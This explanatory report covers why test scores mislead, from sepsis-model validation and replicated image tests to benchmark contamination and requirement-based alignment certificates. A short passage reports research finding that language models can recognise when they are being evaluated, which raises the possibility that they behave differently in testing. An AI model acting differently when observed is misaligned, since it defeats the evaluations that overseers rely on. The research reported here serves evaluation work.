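Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. It uses boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, so it isn't a deep network either. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

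Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on local data. The researchers chose a threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity. The last row of the table below adds a stricter calculation.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
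|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so this time the outside results broadly agree with the developer's. The new version did better than the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

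The threshold transfers much less well between hospitals. A threshold of 14 gives 60% sensitivity at Michigan, but Emory needs 37 to reach the same sensitivity. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or receive far more alerts than it expected.

The study also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. This is a fair way to test the model, but it is misleading for a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the model will find, since almost a third of those at Michigan would have no usable score in time.

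A hospital could use these measurements to set a local test requirement, such as at least 60% sensitivity and sepsis in at least 20% of flagged encounters. Oregon and Emory would pass and Michigan would fail. MetroHealth would pass if the rule applied to the point estimate but fail if it applied to the lower bound, because its interval for the share of flagged encounters with sepsis runs from 19% to 21%. A small hospital would have more trouble deciding because its intervals would be wider.

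The four sites were already using the alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. The study identified sepsis partly by those orders, so some alerts may have counted as correct because they prompted the orders. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then ran it on 198,494 encounters from 2024 without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 with a public health definition. The model and patients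 were the same each time, but the model would meet a required AUC of 0.90 only under the quality reporting definition.

The AUC was also only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including these visits raises the overall AUC because it is easier to rank a seriously ill patient above someone with a minor injury than above another seriously ill patient.

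Dutta and colleagues also reported that, at a threshold score of 9, the model found 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have to evaluate 8.7 encounters for each true case. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. When the researchers kept only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a common test when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75. Hospitals therefore still need to check whether a locally trained model detects sepsis before doctors suspect it.

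In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

### What the FDA asks for

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also set conditions for later devices of the same type. Companies must report sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are correct, each with a confidence interval. They must test under the expected conditions of use and measure how much results vary between operators and cameras. They must also justify treating several images from one patient as independent. The conditions set no minimum for any of these measures, do not require separate results by subgroup and do not mention training accuracy.

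When no minimum is set, the performance of an earlier version can serve as one. According to an analysis by Innolitics, the implicit standard for version 2.3 of IDx-DR was the performance of version 2.0. This makes it harder for an update to reduce accuracy, but it still relies on the earlier judgement that the first version was good enough.

The FDA has not yet finished its broader guidance on devices that use AI. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dates the draft to 7 January 2025 and still called it a draft in May 2026. It covers what companies should submit for approval and how they should design and develop their devices. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance* quotes the agency as saying that it also covers transparency, bias and monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. Such monitoring would matter for a model whose accuracy varies as much between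 hospitals as Epic's did. In early 2026, the final version was on the FDA's B-list, the lower of two priority levels for its planned guidance.

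## Re-made tests for image and language models: when a test score stops predicting

The Epic Sepsis Model did worse at a new hospital, but too much had changed at once to tell why. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by building a new test the same way as an old one and running the same models on both. If the old score was a good estimate, the new score should match it apart from chance differences.

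### New tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new tests for the two image collections used in Zhang's random-label experiments. Developers had been tuning models on the original tests for almost ten years.

For CIFAR-10, the team drew new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the originals came from, and matched the keywords behind each class. Two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers viewed the photographs in grids of 48 and picked out those that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. For each class, the team chose ten new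 photographs with selection frequencies similar to those of the old ones. The new tests contained 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
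| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Wide ResNet made 41 errors per 1,000 pictures on the original CIFAR-10 test, so it would have met a 95% accuracy requirement, but it made 103 errors per 1,000 on new pictures. The models still stayed in almost the same order. The best ImageNet model came third on the new test, and the 16th-best CIFAR-10 model came 14th. The old scores were therefore good for choosing between models but poor for predicting whether a model would reach a fixed minimum accuracy on new pictures.

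### Reuse, harder pictures or chance

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

A is the model's true accuracy on pictures of the old kind, and B is its true accuracy on pictures of the new kind. The old score exceeds A if developers have tuned their models to the specific pictures in the old test. A exceeds B if the new pictures are harder. The new score differs from B only by chance, because nobody had tuned a model to the new pictures.

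Chance is too small to explain the drops. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% interval extends at most one point either side of the score.

Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If tuning to the old tests had driven the gains, later models should have gained less on the new tests than on the old ones, because they had benefited from more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

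Harder pictures would explain the results much better. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between a classifier's skill and a picture's difficulty. If we convert every accuracy into standard deviations on the normal curve, where 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, making all the pictures harder by the same amount lowers every classifier's value equally. A reduction of 0.45 reproduces all four CIFAR-10 drops in the table to within half a point. The same reduction removes fewer points near 100%, so the best classifier's drop of only 2.9 points doesn't show that it handles harder pictures better.

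The team also built two easier ImageNet tests from the same pool of photographs.

| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The team had checked the labels in all three sets, but average accuracy still varied by 14 points. A requirement such as "75% on ImageNet-style photographs" therefore means little unless it also specifies how to choose the photographs.

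The models lost almost 12 points on the matched set, even though its selection frequency was slightly higher than the original test's 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this loss to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a photograph is. ImageNet's creators had already removed unclear photographs, while the Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr photograph that eight of ten workers picked was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score.

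Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads every time and match the rigged coins. In ten more flips, that coin would almost certainly land tails at least once.

When they showed each photograph to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Anyone who replaces a used test set, as EASA requires after some kinds of rework, could make the same mistake. If the new examples come from a harder source and the developers match them using a noisy measure, a network can fail the new test even though it has not become worse.

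### Picking the best of many models

Reusing a test can still inflate scores, even if it explains little of the drop on ImageNet. Suppose 100 networks all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on a test of 1,000 cases. The best score will average about 92.3%. More than 80% of the time, at least one of the 100 would meet a test requirement of 92%, although none is that accurate. With 10,000 test cases, the best score would average about 90.7%. Real networks make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect.

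The inflation grows much faster if developers use each score to design the next attempt. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that involves no learning at all. A contest has 12,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them. The attacker works as follows:

1. Submit random answers many times.
2. Keep the submissions that score better than 50%.
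3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the submissions kept.

The attacker keeps submissions that each match slightly more than half of the 4,000 public answers, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 submissions, the expected score is about 61% on the public questions and still 50% on the other 8,000.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what each attempt reveals. It reports a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This hides from the attacker most of the lucky differences that the vote depends on. For k submissions and n test cases, the Ladder's worst error is on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). The attack forces an error on the order of √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard, so the number of submissions matters far more there. On 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest,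 the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout uses the training score to protect the test data. If the training and test scores are close, the developer receives only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives the test score with a little random noise added, so the developer learns about the test data mainly when the model has overfitted.

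In ordinary use, the danger seems smaller than the attack suggests. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied over 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their progress against one test set as they worked, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the rankings from the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

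There are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest about detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, but it illustrates this partly with the contests that had the largest differences between public and final scores, which don't contradict a finding about typical contests.

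Small tests deserve more suspicion. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a visual puzzle contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 systems each solved 30% of such tasks on average, with independent errors, the luckiest would score about 48%, even if the tasks stayed secret.

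### GSM1k: a new version of a published arithmetic test

Developers of language models face a more direct problem, because they train their models on text from across the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

OpenAI published GSM8k, a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021. By mid-2024, the best models scored over 95% on it. To find out how much of this success came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a new test, GSM1k. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model and aimed to match the numbers of solution steps in GSM8k. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed.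 After further checks and removals to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8k, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained.

Because a harder test would also lower the scores, the team compared the difficulty in several ways:

- Nineteen people tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.
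- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8k did not yet exist, did about equally well on both tests.

These checks are better than those for the new ImageNet test because they measure difficulty directly, on people and on models that could not have seen the old problems. The new problems do not seem harder, though 14 solvers are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty.

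The team then tested many models between April and July 2024. In the final version of the paper, the largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new test at almost every size. The leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.7 points between two tests of this size for a single model with an accuracy near 70%, so consistent drops across a family are stronger evidence than most of the individual drops.

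To look for memorisation, the team calculated the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract labels this figure r², but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself.) This is modest evidence, and some models do not fit the pattern. Llemma's training data contained a few GSM8k problems, and it assigned the test text a high probability, but it had almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, though it assigned the text a fairly low probability.

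Contamination therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training problems similar to GSM8k's, or picked the version of a model that scored best on GSM8k. Picking a version this way uses the test as validation data, which inflates the model's score even if the model never trained on a test question.

A model whose score drops may still be able to do more than recite. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half the new problems, so it had real ability, though less than its original score suggested.

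The team kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. The team still had to send the questions to outside companies to test their models, so it held back some extra problems in case the others leaked.

### SWE-bench Verified: known answers and faulty tests

Even without contamination, a score can mislead if the test marks correct answers as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports both problems in a widely used programming test. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and must write a fix. Hidden test programs then check the fix.

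OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and insisted on details the description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair with a different function name failed.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for additional work. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
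- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. That share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 from the description alone, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points in total, that seemed almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the problem description left it out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

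This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores. GPT-5 also had the correct repair and up to 15 turns to get the models to reproduce it, although OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The two problems reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply the arbitrary function name that a narrow test requires. If the estimate of 83.6% is right, models that had seen the answers would most easily meet a test requirement of 85%.

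OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the older test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A new test can keep its questions hidden and still have a faulty answer key, or the reverse.

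### Why contamination narrows the gap

Suppose a share c of the test questions also appears in the training data, and the model does as well on these as on the rest of its training data. If T is its training accuracy and S its accuracy on questions it has not seen, then:

measured test accuracy = c × T + (1 − c) × S

apparent gap = (1 − c) × (T − S)

In this invented example, the model has a training accuracy of 98% and gets 78% of unseen questions right.

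| Share of test questions in the training data | Measured test accuracy | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 20 |
| 25% | 83% | 15 |
| 50% | 88% | 10 |
| 100% | 98% | 0 |

With half the questions leaked, the model meets a test requirement of 85% and the gap between its training and test accuracy halves, although it is no better at answering new questions. A gap much smaller than in earlier models can therefore be a warning of leaked questions, but a model that has mastered the task also has a small gap. The leading models did about equally well on the old problems in GSM8k and the new ones in GSM1k, which makes their high scores credible.

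Developers try to prevent contamination by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss reworded copies. Another option is to generate new questions by changing the numbers in old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues point out that these questions cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, so a model could learn the templates without learning to solve other problems.

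### Many pass marks instead of one

A bearing classifier has one task, and every test case has a label. A general-purpose language model may write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. It is trained largely to predict the next piece of text, so its training score does not measure the share of these tasks it does correctly. Test accuracy averaged over all the tasks would not be much more useful, because excellent summaries could offset dangerous medical answers in the average.

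A company could instead set a separate pass mark for each kind of behaviour, like the separate limits for each type of pedestrian. For example, it could require that at least 90% of repairs work, that at most 1% of medical answers contain a wrong dose, and that the model refuses at most 2% of harmless requests. But nobody can list everything a general-purpose model should do, so the company also needs to know whether a model that meets the written requirements would meet the unwritten ones.

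Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat this as another problem of generalisation. They define alignment as agreement between what people want from a system and the measurable goal that developers train it on. They represent each requirement by a loss (a measure of how bad an answer is), a source of examples, and the highest acceptable average loss, τ. They imagine a large population of such requirements, where developers train the model on some and test it on others drawn at random from the same population.

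Their example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B but handles rare hazards much worse. A can still score better on average because hazards are so rare. With separate requirements for wide roads and hazards, A gets no credit for accuracy beyond the wide-road requirement and still fails the hazard requirement.

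### A certificate for requirements nobody tested

The paper's simplest result is a test that a finished model has to pass without a single failure. The tester chooses three numbers: a margin γ for violations too small to matter, a tolerated share ε of violated requirements, and a permitted risk δ of accepting a bad model. For losses between 0 and 1, the test needs

- n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, drawn at random, and
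- k = ln 2 / (2γ²) fresh examples for each one.

With all three numbers set to 0.05, this comes to 120 requirements with 139 examples each, or 16,680 examples. The reasoning has three steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 139 examples are enough to catch a requirement that the model violates by more than five percentage points at least half the time.
2. If the model violates more than 5% of the population by that much, each randomly drawn requirement has a chance of more than 2.5% of exposing it.
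3. The chance that all 120 requirements miss the problem is therefore below 0.975 to the power of 120, or about 4.8%.

As with an ordinary test requirement, the result does not depend on the model's size or how developers trained it, because the model is fixed before the tester draws the examples.

A model that passes may still violate up to 5% of the requirements by any amount, and these could be the most dangerous ones unless the population gives them extra weight. If developers submitted 100 bad models, up to five could be expected to pass, and all the accepted models would be bad, so a pass does not mean that a model is acceptable with 95% probability. Developers who repair a model after it fails need newly drawn requirements for the next attempt.

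Good models can fail, too. Suppose every requirement allows an error rate of up to 10%, and a model's true error rate is 5% on each. With 139 examples per requirement, the model would fail any one requirement about 1% of the time, so it would pass all 120 only about 30% of the time. Using 500 examples per requirement would almost remove this problem but would take 60,000 examples in total.

The biggest limitation, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge, is that their guarantees apply only to the population from which the tester draws. If nobody thought to include wrong doses for children, no number of random draws will test for them. They suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. Hundreds of near-copies would not help either. The runway-sign detector's operational profile had the same problem, but airports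 and lighting conditions are much easier to list than human intentions.

A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in use, and no sample of test requirements would reveal the difference. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They did not measure whether recognising a test changed a model's behaviour.

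Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a "mis-alignment gap", the counterpart of the generalisation gap. For each requirement, they square the amount by which the model exceeds the permitted loss, or count zero if it doesn't. The gap is the average of these values over the whole population minus their average over the training requirements. As with ordinary accuracy, a small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements.

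Measuring this gap takes much more work than the pass-or-fail test. To estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the paper's basic method needs 14,023 fresh requirements and 560,920 examples. This estimate is still crude, because a requirement that the model misses by 20 percentage points adds only 0.04 before averaging. A more refined method needs fewer examples, but the paper proves that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of fresh requirements that grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error in the estimate.

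The paper also describes a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a model is failing and combines the resulting models. The method's guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. The guarantee assumes that a single model could meet all of them with room to spare, and that ordinary training can find a nearly optimal model for every weighting. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and leaves open how many requirements developers must train on before a model can be expected to meet the rest.
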